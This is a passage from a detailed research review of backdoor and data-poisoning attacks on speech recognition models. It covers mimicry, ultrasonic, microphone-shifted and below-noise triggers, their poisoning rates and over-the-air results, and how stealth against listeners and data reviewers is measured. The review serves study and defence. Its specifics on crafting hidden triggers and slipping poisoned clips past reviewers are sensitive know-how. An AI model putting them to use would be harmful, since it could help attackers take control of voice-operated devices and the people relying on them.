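| Bark | 14.9% | 18.6% |
| Beep | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| Bark, then beep | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| Beep, then bark | 81.9% | 14.2% |

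The backdoor activated only when the two sounds came in the right order. With either sound alone, or with the two reversed, the backdoored model made slightly fewer errors than the clean one, perhaps because its training had included similar noise. The siren in the main experiments was more destructive than the pair, raising the word error rate to 98.4%. But both sounds in the pair are real, so the attacker does not have to optimise a waveform or make an artificial sound pass for a natural one.

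### What the attacker has to control

In Shi and colleagues' attack, the attacker controls the training and optimises the trigger and the model together, so that each adapts to the other. This requires access to the network and the whole training set, and the ability to run the optimisation. A volunteer who uploads clips to a crowdsourced collection has none of these. A dishonest training contractor could carry out the attack, as could someone who publishes a finished model for others to use.

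Lan and colleagues tried an attack without this control, in which the attacker has access only to recordings of the target word. The attacker collects other speech, trains a substitute model on it and optimises the trigger against the substitute, hoping it will also work on the victim's model. In tests on command words, the attack success rate exceeded 89% in all sixteen pairings of four network designs. This shows that an attacker can optimise a trigger without access to the victim's network, but the experiments did not test mimicry. Lan and colleagues limited the trigger's loudness and did not make it resemble any particular sound.

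Their attack also needed many recordings. By default, they altered 70% of the target word's training clips, or about 1,600 if the collection was spread evenly over its ten words. The attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time when they altered only 10%, the lowest share they tried, which would be about 230 clips on the same assumption.

Attackers can now gain control of training more easily. In the attack by Yun and colleagues, the attacker retrains a published acoustic foundation model with one pass through about 115 hours of speech. The attacker needs a developer to choose the altered copy, but doesn't need the original training data or a contract with the victim. Yun and colleagues did not optimise a mimicry trigger, but an attacker who retrains the model already has the access that joint optimisation requires.

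Even an attacker with that access faces practical limits. Lan and colleagues' restaurant test shows how much less effective an optimised trigger can be in a noisy room. Noise cancellation in the device may also weaken the trigger before it reaches the model. People may ignore one chirp near an open window but become suspicious if they hear the same chirp during every command, especially at night or in a room without windows.

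Some later researchers consider such sounds noticeable. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pmeta-TLA*, describe Shi and colleagues' trigger as a short noisy clip and class it as perceptible. They instead alter the timbre of part of the speaker's voice. Zhang and colleagues say that triggers made from environmental sounds are audible, so a user could notice them when listening to the training data or, if alert to odd noises, when using the device. Six of the seven researchers in Zhang's group had worked on the mimicry trigger two years earlier. Their new attack kept the random positions and simulated echoes but replaced the imitation birdsong with a sound meant to be inaudible.

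## Three kinds of inaudible trigger

People can't hear a sound when its pitch is too high or when background noise covers it. Attackers can use ultrasound in two ways. A system with a high enough sampling rate records an ultrasonic tone directly. At lower sampling rates, distortion inside the microphone can turn ultrasound into a signal within the frequency range of human hearing. A third kind, the below-noise trigger, uses frequencies within that range but is faint enough for background noise to cover it.

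Researchers sometimes confuse these three kinds. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting audio backdoors, lists the trigger of Zhang and colleagues as ultrasonic, although it lies below 8 kHz and any ordinary loudspeaker can play it. A device that samples at 16 kHz can't record a 21 kHz tone, but it can pick up the other two kinds of trigger.

### A tone the system records as ultrasound

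Koffas and colleagues wanted to show the risk of high sampling rates, so they deliberately did not use microphone distortion. Public speech-to-text services accept high rates even though 16 kHz is the usual recommendation. The trigger was a pure 21 kHz tone, which the researchers tested on ten command words (21,312 clips) and on thirty (58,252 clips). They attacked a small convolutional network with about 285,000 adjustable weights, a large one with about six million, and an LSTM with an attention layer, which gives some moments of the clip more influence than others. They ran every experiment 15 times.

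For most experiments on the convolutional networks, Koffas and colleagues altered no more than 80 training clips, or 0.59% of the ten-word training set and 0.21% of the thirty-word set. They kept the number this low because a stronger attack would have hidden the differences between triggers. With 200 altered clips, even a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the recording brought the attack success rate close to its maximum. The attack was less successful on the LSTM, even with up to 160 altered clips. With 200 clips and a 20-millisecond tone, the LSTM's attention layer did not pick out the trigger.

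The attack success rate rose roughly linearly with the length of the tone, over a range of 20 milliseconds to one second, so an attacker has little reason to use a short tone if nobody can hear a long one. On the small convolutional network, tones of a quarter of a second or more worked well with only 20 altered clips, or about 0.05% of the thirty-word training set.

When the tone was long, its position made no difference to the convolutional networks. With short tones, the small network did worst when the tone was in the middle, where it overlapped the spoken word. The LSTM responded best to a tone at the end, and the large network did slightly better with one at the beginning.

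Koffas and colleagues also split the tone into five equal pieces and spread them over the clip. This helped the small network and the LSTM considerably, but it helped the large network only when the tone lasted 20 milliseconds in total. Much of the benefit probably comes from affecting more frames. Splitting a 20-millisecond tone raises the number of frames it falls within from four or five to about 14 or 15. For a 250-millisecond tone, the number rises only from about 27 to 37, so there is much less to gain.

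The backdoor had little effect on benign accuracy. The largest average drop was on the large network with thirty words, from 95.14% to 93.52%, but the backdoored network's accuracy had a spread of 3.6 points, so the drop may be due to chance. Koffas and colleagues noticed a faint click at the start of the trigger when they played a poisoned file very loudly. When a tone starts abruptly, it briefly contains other frequencies, some of them audible, and these probably caused the click.

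#### The test on a phone

For the over-the-air test, Koffas and colleagues put the small convolutional network into an Android app that recorded one-second clips and displayed any word the model gave a probability of at least 50%. They used their strongest trigger, the one-second tone with 80 altered training clips. A laptop or cheap home cinema speakers played the tone while the phone lay beside the source or 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres away.

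With the laptop, the attack success rate was high only when the phone was next to it. With the home cinema speakers, the rate exceeded 80% at distances up to 1 metre. Both results are for a silent room. When somebody spoke one of the other nine words at a normal volume, the model recognised the speech and the backdoor failed, because the tone was weaker than the voice at every distance. The trigger was more likely to work when the speech was quiet or some way from the phone.

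The tone could therefore make an idle device act as if someone had said "off", but it could not reliably replace a command that a user was giving. Koffas and colleagues expect stronger equipment to do better, which is plausible, but their paper does not test it. Zhang and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they write that low-pass filters rule out such triggers in physical attacks. The phone did record the tone, because the app used a high sampling rate and nothing in the phone removed 21 kHz.

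#### Was the tone unusually easy to learn?

The converted Speech Commands files had almost no sound above 8 kHz. Koffas and colleagues used 40 mel bands. If the bands followed the spacing formula given earlier and reached 22.05 kHz, about eleven were nearly empty in every clean clip, and the trigger appeared in the highest one.

This probably made the trigger easier to learn, because the features depend on the logarithm of the energy in each band. If the top band otherwise contains a millionth of the tone's energy, the tone raises the band's level by 60 decibels. In a real 44.1 kHz recording, the band also contains some hiss from the microphone and the room. If that hiss has a tenth of the tone's energy, the tone raises the level by only about 10 decibels. The network would then have to distinguish the tone from ordinary variation in the hiss, and 20 altered clips might not be enough.

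The empty band may also help explain the failure during speech. Live speech recorded at 44.1 kHz contains energy above 8 kHz, especially in sounds like "s", and the model had never been trained on such speech. MFCCs combine all the bands, so this unfamiliar energy changes the same numbers that the tone changes. The voice cannot have drowned out the tone directly, because people produce very little sound at 21 kHz.

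One result suggests that an empty band isn't essential. Xin and colleagues achieved 99.79% with a 21 kHz tone on recordings of people eating, which were probably made at 44.1 kHz and so would have contained real high-frequency sound. But they poisoned 5% of the training data, more than 20 times the share in the thirty-word experiment, and the tone lasted for the whole clip. Their result shows that a network can learn the tone in real recordings, but not that a few dozen clips would be enough. A direct test would repeat the experiment on speech originally recorded at a high sampling rate, such as AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits that Zhang and colleagues used at 48 kHz.

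Wang and colleagues reproduced the ultrasonic attack in 2026 with a 100% success rate, but their work does not settle the question. They poisoned 20% of the training data and used datasets recorded at 16 kHz. Like Cai and colleagues, they must have either raised the sampling rate, which leaves the same empty band, or let the tone fold down into the audible range. They also left the ultrasonic trigger out of their over-the-air tests.

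### Ultrasound that the microphone shifts down

Inside a microphone, an amplifier makes the diaphragm's small voltage about ten times larger before the filter removes the frequencies that the converter can't handle. Ideally, the output voltage is proportional to the sound pressure. *BackDoor* (Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury, 2017), which is about microphones rather than poisoned models, showed that at ultrasonic frequencies above about 25 kHz, the output also includes a noticeable part proportional to the square of the pressure.

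Squaring creates new frequencies. If the input is two tones, sin a and sin b, then

(sin a + sin b)² = sin² a + sin² b + cos(a − b) − cos(a + b)

With tones at 50 and 40 kHz, the term cos(a − b) is a tone at the difference between them, 10 kHz. The other terms are a constant and tones at 80, 90 and 100 kHz. The filter removes those high tones and the two original ones but passes the 10 kHz tone, which is within the recordable range. Software that has only the recording can't remove this tone by filtering out ultrasound, because the recording no longer contains any.

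Roy and colleagues played tones at 45 and 50 kHz to two smartphones, a smartwatch, a video camera, a laptop and hearing aids, among other devices. All of them recorded a clear 5 kHz tone, which a system that samples at 16 kHz can also capture.

Loudspeakers distort sound in a similar way, so a loudspeaker that plays both tones may produce the difference tone itself, and people in the room will hear it. Roy and colleagues avoided this by playing the frequencies through separate loudspeakers, so that they mixed only in the microphone. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) adds that several unrelated ultrasonic sources operating at once can also produce audible sounds, which could reveal an attack.

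#### From voice commands to backdoors

Roy and colleagues used the effect to jam microphones silently. Later the same year, other researchers used it to send speech commands to models with no backdoor. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and Yan, 2017) gave silent commands to Siri, Alexa, Google Now and other assistants. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), similar commands succeeded every time against an Android phone 3 metres away and 80% of the time against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. According to the 2019 survey, the DolphinAttack researchers later increased their range from 1.7 to 19.8 metres with an array of ultrasonic transmitters and a stronger amplifier.

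In *The Silent Manipulator* (2023), Zheng, Li and colleagues applied the effect to speech recognition backdoors. Wang and colleagues class this attack as one where the attacker can poison the training data but does not control the training. UltraBD, an earlier ultrasonic attack on speaker verification, needs a more powerful attacker. Zhang and colleagues list it as requiring control of the training.

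In an attack of this kind, the attacker plays ultrasound, but the model receives the lower-frequency signal that comes out of the microphone. The poisoned training files must contain something close to that signal, so someone who plays them may hear a trigger that nobody in the room can hear. Koffas and colleagues' tone is ultrasonic both in the room and in the files, so apart from the click it is inaudible in the files too.

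The attacker also has to predict how the microphone will change the signal. *Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound* (Li, Ze and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem. In its attack, ultrasound played while a user registers their voice contaminates the stored voiceprint so that the system also accepts the attacker. This is not a backdoor in the sense used here, because the model stays unchanged, but the signal takes the same route through the microphone as in *The Silent Manipulator*.

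Li and colleagues first tried playing recordings of the victim's voice on an ultrasonic carrier. They took 30 sentences from each of six speakers, placed the transmitter 30 centimetres from two phones and measured how closely the result matched each speaker's voiceprint. On four speaker recognition models, the average similarity was between 0.24 and 0.32, always below the threshold for acceptance. The same recordings played through an ordinary loudspeaker scored between 0.69 and 0.77 and passed the threshold on all four.

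The squaring causes much of the damage. When a recording m varies the strength of an ultrasonic carrier, the microphone's output contains a part proportional to (1 + m)², which equals 1 + 2m + m². The 2m term is the recording the attacker wanted, while m² is an unwanted mixture of the recording with itself. If m contains tones at 300 and 340 Hz, m² adds tones at 40, 600, 640 and 680 Hz. Li and colleagues observed both energy concentrated at very low frequencies and new mixtures at other frequencies.

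Li and colleagues found that sending a command by ultrasound distorts it differently each time. A backdoor trigger could still work if the distortion were consistent, because it doesn't have to sound like anyone. They played the same commands three times as ordinary sound and three times by ultrasound. The ordinary recordings were almost identical, while the ultrasonic ones differed markedly, which they attribute to imperfections in the longer chain of equipment. In their own attack, they used a few simple tones instead of speech, because the distortion affects a simpler signal less, and allowed for random changes in the victim's words, timing and volume. A backdoor trigger sent through the same equipment needs a similar tolerance for variation.

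Walls and other barriers also stop airborne ultrasound. *SUAD* (2025) describes an attack that instead sends ultrasonic commands through a table from a transmitter fixed underneath, which requires access to the victim's table. Like DolphinAttack, it injects commands into unpoisoned assistants.

### A signal below the background noise

The trigger Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 needs no special transmitter. They treated the spectrogram as an image and applied a further Fourier transform to it. Each component of this second transform is a regular ripple across the image, spread over many moments and frequencies. A trigger made from these ripples can be weak at every point and still form a consistent pattern.

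Before choosing the ripples, they checked whether a network can use patterns this faint. They trained a ResNet to recognise ten words and then removed most of the ripples from the test spectrograms. Keeping only the broadest 10% reduced the sound's average peak amplitude from 0.362 to 0.026, or by about 23 decibels. The network still recognised 72.9% of the words, compared with 88.9% for complete spectrograms. With only the finest 0.5% of the ripples, it recognised 46.1%, compared with 10% for guessing.

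To build the trigger, Zhang and colleagues added one ripple at a time to clean recordings and measured how much each one changed a clean model's scores. They kept roughly the 5% with the greatest effect and weakened these until they considered the result inaudible. An attacker can do this on their own model. When the researchers chose the ripples with one network and attacked another, the attack success rate was at least 93.09% for command words and 82.19% for speaker recognition.

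The attack has two versions. In the poisoning version, the attacker only contributes altered clips with false labels. In the other, the attacker runs the training and adjusts the trigger along with the model, penalizing energy at the frequencies the ear is most sensitive to. In tests on sound files, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was between 98.22% and 99.94% across six networks and three speech datasets. Benign accuracy fell by at most 1.72 percentage points.

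#### How far below the noise

Zhang and colleagues measure faintness with a signal-to-noise ratio in which the trigger is the signal and the background noise is the noise. Speech does not enter into it. They report −3.54 decibels for the poisoning version and −7.71 for the version where the attacker runs the training. A ratio in decibels is ten times the logarithm of the power ratio, so −3.54 decibels means

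trigger power ÷ noise power = 10^(−0.354) ≈ 0.44

The trigger has a little less than half the power of the noise. At −7.71 decibels it has about 17%.

These ratios are much higher than those from the tests on files, which were never above −10.6 decibels and in one case were as low as −95.5. A trigger at −95.5 decibels has less than a billionth of the noise's power. A network can still detect it in a file, where the attacker adds the trigger directly to the data and nothing disturbs it, but no real microphone could recover it from the air. The higher ratios therefore probably describe triggers strong enough for a microphone to pick up when they are played in a room.

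A trigger can be audible even when its ratio to the noise is below 0 dB, because the ear separates sounds by frequency. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over 8,000 Hz and the trigger is a pure tone with 0.44 times the noise's total power. A band 160 Hz wide around the tone contains only a fiftieth of the noise's power, so the tone is about 22 times as powerful as the noise there and easy to hear. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the trigger stay below the noise at every frequency, but a single average ratio isn't enough to show that it did.

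The condition also depends on the room. One of the test offices had a noise level of 40.8 decibels, so a trigger 3.54 decibels below the noise would play at about 37 decibels. At the same volume in a bedroom with a noise level of 30 decibels, the trigger would be about 7 decibels above the noise.

#### Why a model can detect it

A faint pattern is easier to detect when its shape is known and the detector can combine evidence from many places. Suppose the trigger slightly raises or lowers 100 measurements in a known way, and the noise in each is independent. If the detector flips the sign of the measurements that the trigger lowers and then adds all 100, the trigger's contributions sum to 100 times the amplitude of one, which is 10,000 times the power. The noise partly cancels, so its total power grows only 100 times. The ratio of trigger power to noise power therefore improves by a factor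 of 100, from 0.44 to 44, or from −3.54 to about 16.5 decibels.

One second of sound gives far more than 100 measurements. The spectrograms in the ResNet test had 124 × 129 cells, almost 16,000. A real network gains less from them than this ideal detector would, because neighbouring cells overlap and speech interferes with many of them, but it still has more than enough.

A listener has no such template. The ear combines sound over short periods and within bands of neighbouring frequencies, but the listener has never learned to detect this particular pattern of tiny changes across a whole second. The network learns the pattern from the poisoned training data. With 5% of the data poisoned, the Speech Commands training set would have contained about 600 examples of the trigger, all with the attacker's label.

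#### In offices and an apartment

Zhang and colleagues tested the trigger over the air in two offices and an apartment, at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2 metres, with an ordinary loudspeaker and a USB microphone. The model was their simplest convolutional network, which recognised about 73% of clean command words. In most tests, they mixed the trigger into recorded speech and played the result at about conversational volume.

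A real attacker would have to play the trigger while someone else spoke. Zhang and colleagues tested this in one office with three people reading command words. The table gives the range of attack success rates, in percent, across rooms or speakers and distances.

| Test | Poisoning only | Attacker runs the training |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger mixed into recorded speech, no simulated echoes in training | 41.0–49.5 | 63.0–75.5 |
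| Trigger mixed into recorded speech, simulated echoes | 80.5–90.5 | 84.0–93.0 |
| Live speech, no simulated echoes | 35.0–41.0 | 40.5–44.0 |
| Live speech, simulated echoes | 65.5–72.0 | 73.0–76.0 |

The individual results with simulated echoes average 81% across recorded and live speech, which matches Zhang and colleagues' headline figure for physical attacks. Live speech is the more relevant test. There, an attacker who could only poison data succeeded about two times in three with simulated echoes, but most attempts failed without them. Distance made little difference up to 2 metres.

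They then played white noise at 55 decibels from another loudspeaker. For the version in which the attacker runs the training, the average attack success rate on live speech fell from about 74% to 65%, a surprisingly small drop. If the trigger was 7.71 decibels below the office's usual noise, it played at about 33 decibels, and the added noise had roughly 150 times its power. Either the network combines a very large number of faint measurements, or the trigger was louder at the microphone than the quoted ratio suggests. Measuring the trigger and the noise at the microphone would show which explanation is right.

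### What each trigger needs

The requirements below are based on these experiments and on the physics of each route. The distances are the ones researchers tested, and different equipment could change them.

| | Ultrasonic tone recorded as it is | Ultrasound shifted by the microphone | Below-noise trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker | Must play 21 kHz; a laptop's worked only right beside the phone | Usually a dedicated ultrasonic transmitter; more power gives more range | Ordinary |
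| Microphone | Must respond at 21 kHz, with no filter that removes it | Must distort ultrasound before filtering, as many common devices do | Ordinary |
| Sampling rate | Above 42 kHz | 16 kHz is enough if the shifted signal is below 8 kHz | 16 kHz is enough |
| Room | Near silence; source within about 1 metre | No barrier in the way, or a shared solid surface | Steady noise louder than the trigger; tested at up to 2 metres |
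| Poisoned file when played | Inaudible, apart from a possible faint click | Contains the trigger at ordinary frequencies, so it may be audible | Contains a faint trigger, which a very clean recording might expose |

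## What stealth means and how it has been tested

A trigger's stealth depends on who might notice it. Koffas and colleagues argue that an inaudible trigger can last as long as the attacker likes without raising suspicion. That may be true of people in the room, but anyone who opens a poisoned file in an audio editor can see a 21 kHz tone as a bright line on the spectrogram.

### Hidden from whom?

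Stealth can be judged against at least four observers. A person in the room hears whatever the attacker plays, but usually has no reason to listen closely. A person checking the training data can replay a clip, view its spectrogram and compare it with its label, but doesn't know what was happening where the speaker recorded it. A tester measuring accuracy sees only the model's results on ordinary recordings. Automated detection software searches the data, the model or incoming audio for statistical signs of a backdoor.

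A trigger may go unnoticed by one observer or in one setting but not in another. People may ignore birdsong in a garden but not in a quiet office at night. Nobody in the room can hear ultrasound, but if a microphone shifts it to audible frequencies, someone who plays the poisoned training file may hear it. Krčo and colleagues used the victim's own voice as the trigger, which leaves no extra sound to notice, but one of their models responded to so many other speakers that an accuracy test could have exposed the attack.

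### When the label gives the trigger away

Suppose an attacker hides a trigger perfectly in recordings of "yes" and labels them "off". A person checking the data can spot these clips without hearing the trigger, because the label is obviously wrong. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 clips has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of containing at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Volunteers also make mistakes, so one wrong label is weak evidence of an attack, but several different words all labelled "off" would look deliberate.

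Clean-label poisoning removes this evidence, because the attacker alters only genuine recordings of "off". The model learns to associate the trigger with "off", and the attacker later plays the trigger while somebody says "yes".

The association between trigger and label is harder to teach when the altered recordings keep their correct labels. If a recording of "yes" is mislabelled "off", the model has to learn the trigger to reduce its loss because nothing else predicts the label, whereas in a genuine recording of "off" the word already predicts the label and the trigger adds little. The attacker therefore has to alter a large share of one word's recordings. Xin and colleagues altered about half in their experiment with rain, and the attack by Lan and colleagues alters 70% by default.

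Altering so many recordings can itself reveal the attack. Lan and colleagues found that benign accuracy fell sharply as the share of altered target-word recordings approached 100%, because the training data then included almost no examples of that word without the trigger. Someone who listens to the clips one word at a time could also notice the trigger recurring. If 70% of the "off" clips contain a whistle, five random ones will include three or four whistles on average, while clips of other words contain none.

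### Ratios, scores and unaffected models

Many researchers support a claim of stealth with a calculation. Lan and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio in which the speech is the signal and the trigger is the noise:

ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the speech ÷ energy of the trigger)

At their default signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the trigger has a thousandth of the speech's energy, so a high ratio means a quiet trigger. Zhang and colleagues treat the trigger as the signal and the background as the noise, so a quiet trigger has a low ratio in their figures, and the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

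An average over the whole clip also doesn't show how loud the trigger is at any moment. If a trigger has a thousandth of the speech's energy but lasts only a tenth of a second in a one-second clip, its power while it plays is a hundredth of the speech's average power, or 20 decibels below the speech instead of the 30 given by the whole-clip average. The whole-clip ratio is the same whether the trigger falls under a loud vowel or in the silence before the word, where it is much easier to hear.

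Other researchers use software that compares the altered recording with the original. PESQ, a common score, estimates speech quality using a model of human hearing. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) combines it with automatic checks of whether the speaker still sounds like the same person and whether the words are still recognisable. These scores suit triggers meant to leave the recording sounding unchanged, but they fall when rain or birdsong is audible, even where nobody would think it odd.

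How well the scores match human hearing is also uncertain. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses both the signal-to-noise ratio and PESQ but says their relation to human perception is unknown. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) collected ratings of 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips from at least five volunteers per pair. It compared existing scores with these ratings and concluded that a new model closer to human perception was needed.

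A calculation can badly underestimate what listeners notice. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes altered speech designed to stay below a calculated threshold of hearing and still work after simulated playback in a room. Listeners reported noise in 83% of these clips, compared with 6% of the clean ones. The clips were adversarial examples, which need no backdoor, but they involve the same problem of hiding a sound from people.

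In their 2026 attack on acoustic foundation models, Yun and colleagues call a trigger's effect on a clean model a simple measure of how unobtrusive the trigger is. Adding a siren raised a clean transcription model's word error rate only from 11.4% to 14.4%. This shows that the siren did not ruin the recording, which they needed to establish for other reasons, but it does not show whether listeners would notice it. A speech model can learn to ignore a siren that people have good reason to notice.

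In Yun and colleagues' over-the-air test, the siren raised even the clean model's word error rate by about ten points, from 15.3%. The sound level in the room rose from about 60 decibels to about 80 during playback. The researchers did not ask anyone whether they would have ignored the siren.

### Changing the voice instead of adding a sound

*Toward Stealthy Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2024), by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, is the final version of the 2023 study that compared six attacks. They argue that earlier triggers are either plain noise or clips distinct from the speech, so people can hear them or algorithms can find and remove them. They propose changing the speech itself instead.

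The attacks by Cai and colleagues use differences in voice that people mostly ignore. People understand "left" equally well in a high or a low voice, but a network can learn to use the voice to predict the label. Cai and colleagues considered pitch, timbre and loudness, but left out loudness because they thought it varied too little to carry a trigger.

The pitch attack first appeared in *PBSM*, a 2022 paper by Cai, Zhang and colleagues. It raises the whole voice by five semitones, which multiplies every frequency by about 1.33, so a voice at 120 Hz moves to 160 Hz. The attack also inserts a very short high-pitched signal near the loudest part of the word, where the speech helps to mask it. The signal's position varies between clips because the loudest part does.

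The change in pitch alone works as a trigger. On four networks trained to recognise ten words, raising the pitch by one semitone gave attack success rates between 5% and 38%, and five semitones gave 73% to 86%. Adding the short signal increased this to between 90% and 96%. Without the signal, seven semitones worked better than five, but Cai and colleagues warn that too large a shift audibly distorts the speech.

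The timbre attack uses voice-conversion software to make each poisoned clip sound like another person saying the same word. Cai and colleagues planted three of these backdoors in one model, each with its own voice and target label. Similar voices interfered with each other, so the researchers chose voices that were as different as possible, which raised the attack success rate from 88–92% to 93–98%.

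The table gives the 2023 results for ten words, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The ranges cover the four networks. The guitar effect comes from JingleBack, an attack that uses musical effects as triggers.

| Trigger | Clips rated natural (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Loss of benign accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry trigger of Shi and colleagues | 0 | 95.2–97.3 | 0.12–1.14 |
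| Ambient sound (DABA) | 0 | 99.2–99.9 | 0.72–1.55 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 100 | 97.1–99.3 | 0.14–0.47 |
| Guitar effect | 0 | 87.4–95.5 | 0.16–1.05 |
| Raised pitch and short signal | 98 | 90.1–95.8 | 0.08–0.36 |
| Converted voice | 100 | 92.3–99.6 | 0.02–0.39 |

#### What the listeners heard

With ten listeners and five clips per attack, 98% is probably 49 out of 50 judgements. The 2024 version used 30 people and found the same pattern. In the 2022 test, 20 volunteers each heard 20 clips with the pitch trigger. Nineteen found them natural and intelligible, and nobody noticed the inserted signal. With only 20 listeners, however, nobody noticing is still compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

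Shi and colleagues reported no listening test, so the zero for their mimicry trigger comes from a rival group's version of it. The zero for the guitar effect also needs care, because Cai and colleagues chose the style that made the attack most effective and acknowledge that other styles might sound more natural.

Later researchers were more critical of the pitch trigger. *SPBA* (2025), which describes another speech backdoor, reports that the trigger harms speech quality. In its listening test, people heard 30 poisoned clips together with the clean originals. This comparison makes the change in pitch obvious, whereas a listener who hears only the raised voice can't know that the speaker normally sounds lower. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* finds that the pitch trigger does only slight damage, but notes that the timbre trigger changes the voice completely, so software that checks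 the speaker's identity could detect it.

#### What the machine tests covered

Cai and colleagues call their attacks nearly undetectable, but they did not test a detector. They tested ways of removing a backdoor or its trigger. When they fine-tuned the model on clean examples equal to 10% of the training data, the attack success rate stayed above 45% for both attacks. Pruning, which removes neurons that clean speech hardly activates, reduced the attack success rate and benign accuracy by almost the same amount.

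They also tested the pitch attack without its short signal, to simulate a filter removing it. The attack success rate fell from 95.78% to 65.04% on ten words and from 96.63% to 70.62% on thirty. It did not fall further because the raised pitch still acted as a trigger. Krčo and colleagues similarly note that such triggers withstand input filters because they are properties of the speech itself.

When Cai and colleagues plotted the internal features of 2,500 clips, the poisoned clips formed a single cluster whatever word they contained, while the clean clips formed a separate cluster for each word. This suggests that a detector might succeed, since some detectors look for clusters like this.

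#### Without false labels, and in a room

Cai and colleagues also tested clean-label versions. With 9% of the training data poisoned, the average attack success rate was 81% for pitch and 73% for timbre. If the ten words were equally common, each made up 10% of the data, so the attacker had altered about nine in ten recordings of the target word. In the pitch attack, nearly all recordings of "left" would then have been five semitones too high. Comparing the average pitch of each word would reveal this, even if every clip sounded natural on its own.

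In an over-the-air test at half a metre, the average attack success rate was 53% for pitch and 80% for timbre. Cai and colleagues suspect that their phone did not record the short high-pitched signal well. They played complete altered recordings, and Lan and colleagues object that this requires the attacker to have the victim's recording beforehand, which rules out attacking live speech in practice.

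A person in the room would hear a command coming from a loudspeaker, however natural the voice. If the device obeys any voice, an attacker who can play a whole recording could play the command they want without a backdoor. The backdoor is more useful when the system checks who is speaking, or when the attacker wants people nearby to hear a harmless word.

### Unheard or unremarkable

The naturalness ratings do not show whether everyday sounds are stealthy. An attacker who uses an ultrasonic tone wants people to hear nothing, while one who uses birdsong expects people to hear it and hopes they will ignore it. A listener may rate a one-second clip of "left" as unnatural just because it contains birdsong. Cai and colleagues could have controlled for this by including recordings of people speaking while a real bird sang. If listeners had also rated those as unnatural, that would have shown that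 the ratings measured how clean the clips sounded rather than how suspicious they seemed.

The two aims also differ in what happens after someone discovers the trigger. A steady 21 kHz tone in a few dozen volunteers' recordings would look deliberate because nobody would expect it there. Birdsong could easily be innocent background sound, and a person checking Speech Commands would expect some of that because Warden kept noisy recordings in the collection.

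Lan and colleagues similarly object to tests that measure only how much a poisoned clip resembles the original. They instead asked 20 volunteers whether clips were clean or suspicious, and let them answer "unsure". In each of two tasks, the volunteers heard 70 clean clips and 30 poisoned ones. They labeled the clean clips correctly 78.4% of the time.

For Lan and colleagues' own optimised trigger, the figure was 72% when the speech was 40 decibels stronger than the trigger, 68% at 30 decibels and 32% at 20. They describe 68% as close to the result for clean clips, but the two differ by ten points. The 68% is based on 200 answers and the clean figure on 1,400, so if the answers were independent, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The attack success rate began to fall when the trigger was more than 30 decibels weaker than the speech.

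The whistle triggers did worse by this measure. Volunteers called only 19.5% of those clips clean when the whistle's position was fixed and 18% when it varied. Lan and colleagues conclude that people notice whistles when they hear them often, as these volunteers did in 20 of 100 clips. However, almost half the answers were "unsure", so although the whistle was easy to hear, many volunteers could not tell whether it meant anything. They called only 34% of the fixed-position clips and 37.5% of the varied-position clips suspicious, compared with 62% for the optimised trigger at 20 decibels.

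This test simulates someone checking the training data. It does not cover Lan and colleagues' attack on live speakers, in which the trigger was about as loud as the speech. A trigger that passed as clean at a thousandth of the speech's energy might be very noticeable when it is as loud as the speech.

### What a better listening test would need

Listeners should not know what the experiment is about. Lan and colleagues explained backdoor attacks to their volunteers beforehand, which is reasonable when testing a trained data reviewer but overestimates how alert people in a room would be. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) asked 25 colleagues and friends whether clips contained unusual noise or manipulation. The survey page also showed a small picture of each clip's waveform, which might have helped them.

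A listening test should match the attacker's aim. *Dompteur* (2021), a study of adversarial examples, used MUSHRA, a formal test in which people rate several versions of a recording against the original. This is a good way to find out whether they can hear a difference. To test whether birdsong is unremarkable, researchers would have to play it where the attack would happen, at the volume that activates the backdoor, while people do something else. They could then ask an open question, such as whether anything seemed unusual, before mentioning sounds. A second group should hear ordinary birdsong in the same room, because some people will report something odd whatever they hear.

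The test should also last long enough for people to notice repetition. If a user has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious each time a trigger plays, and the chances are independent, the probability that they become suspicious within 50 plays is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. In practice, the chance per play probably grows with repetition. An attacker who needs the backdoor only once can use a trigger that people would soon notice if it were repeated.

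## What a high attack success rate shows

Researchers who report an attack success rate of 99% have usually put the poisoned examples into the training set themselves and added the trigger directly to the test files. The figure is therefore the share of inputs that give the attacker's output once a developer has accepted the poisoned data and the trigger has reached the model intact. A real attacker has to bring about both conditions and then gain something from the model's mistake.

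### The steps of a real attack

The chance that one attempt succeeds is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(attack succeeds) = P(poison accepted) × P(backdoor survives) × P(trigger arrives) × P(target output) × P(harm follows)

Each factor assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. The backdoor survives if it is still in the finished product after the developer has adapted or compressed the model. The trigger arrives if the model receives it in a form close to the one it learned. An experiment on audio files measures only P(target output).

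Suppose an attacker uploads altered clips to a crowdsourced collection, hoping that a company will use it to train a voice-controlled lock. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Enough altered clips pass the collection's checks | 80% | 80.0% |
| The finished product still contains the backdoor | 90% | 72.0% |
| The trigger reaches the model in recognisable form | 75% | 54.0% |
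| The model outputs the target word | 99% | 53.5% |
| The lock acts on that word | 90% | 48.1% |

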